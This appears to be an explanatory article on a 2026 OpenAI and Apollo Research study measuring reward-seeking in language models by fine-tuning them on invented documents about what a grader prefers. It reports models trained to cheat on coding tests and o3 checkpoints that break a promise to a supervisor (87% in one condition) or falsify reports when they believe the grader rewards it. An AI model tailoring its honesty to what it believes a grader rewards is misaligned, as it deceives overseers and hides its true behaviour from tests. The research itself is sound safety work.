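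Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

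To change the model's beliefs, the team fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may suspect a test and change its answers.

Changing only the belief about the grader would not be enough either. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The team therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the opposite. The measure is

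grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap.

To check the method, the team tested versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that it had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The team also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Such training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

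Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints from a capability-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models with different combinations of beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

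The most worrying result is about honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
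| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Someone who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded that training had improved its alignment. The team found a similar pattern in a task that pressured the model to falsify reports.

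These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The team had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a new model could show a small grader gap and still be reward-seeking.

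The study did not test the trait-trained policy, and a run without safety training may have encouraged reward-seeking more than OpenAI's trait rewards would. But the existing controls don't rule out reward-seeking in the trait-trained policy. The helpfulness control would have learned that graders reward helpful answers, which would not necessarily raise its scores for honesty or caution. The health-only policy could have learned from medical conversations that graders reward caution, and then applied this to programming. A more capable policy might also be better at working out what a grader rewards.

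Applying the same method to the trait-trained policy, the helpfulness control and the baseline would test this objection. If the trait-trained policy still kept its promises after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other two policies broke theirs, the trait reward would have produced honesty that doesn't depend on the grader's approval.
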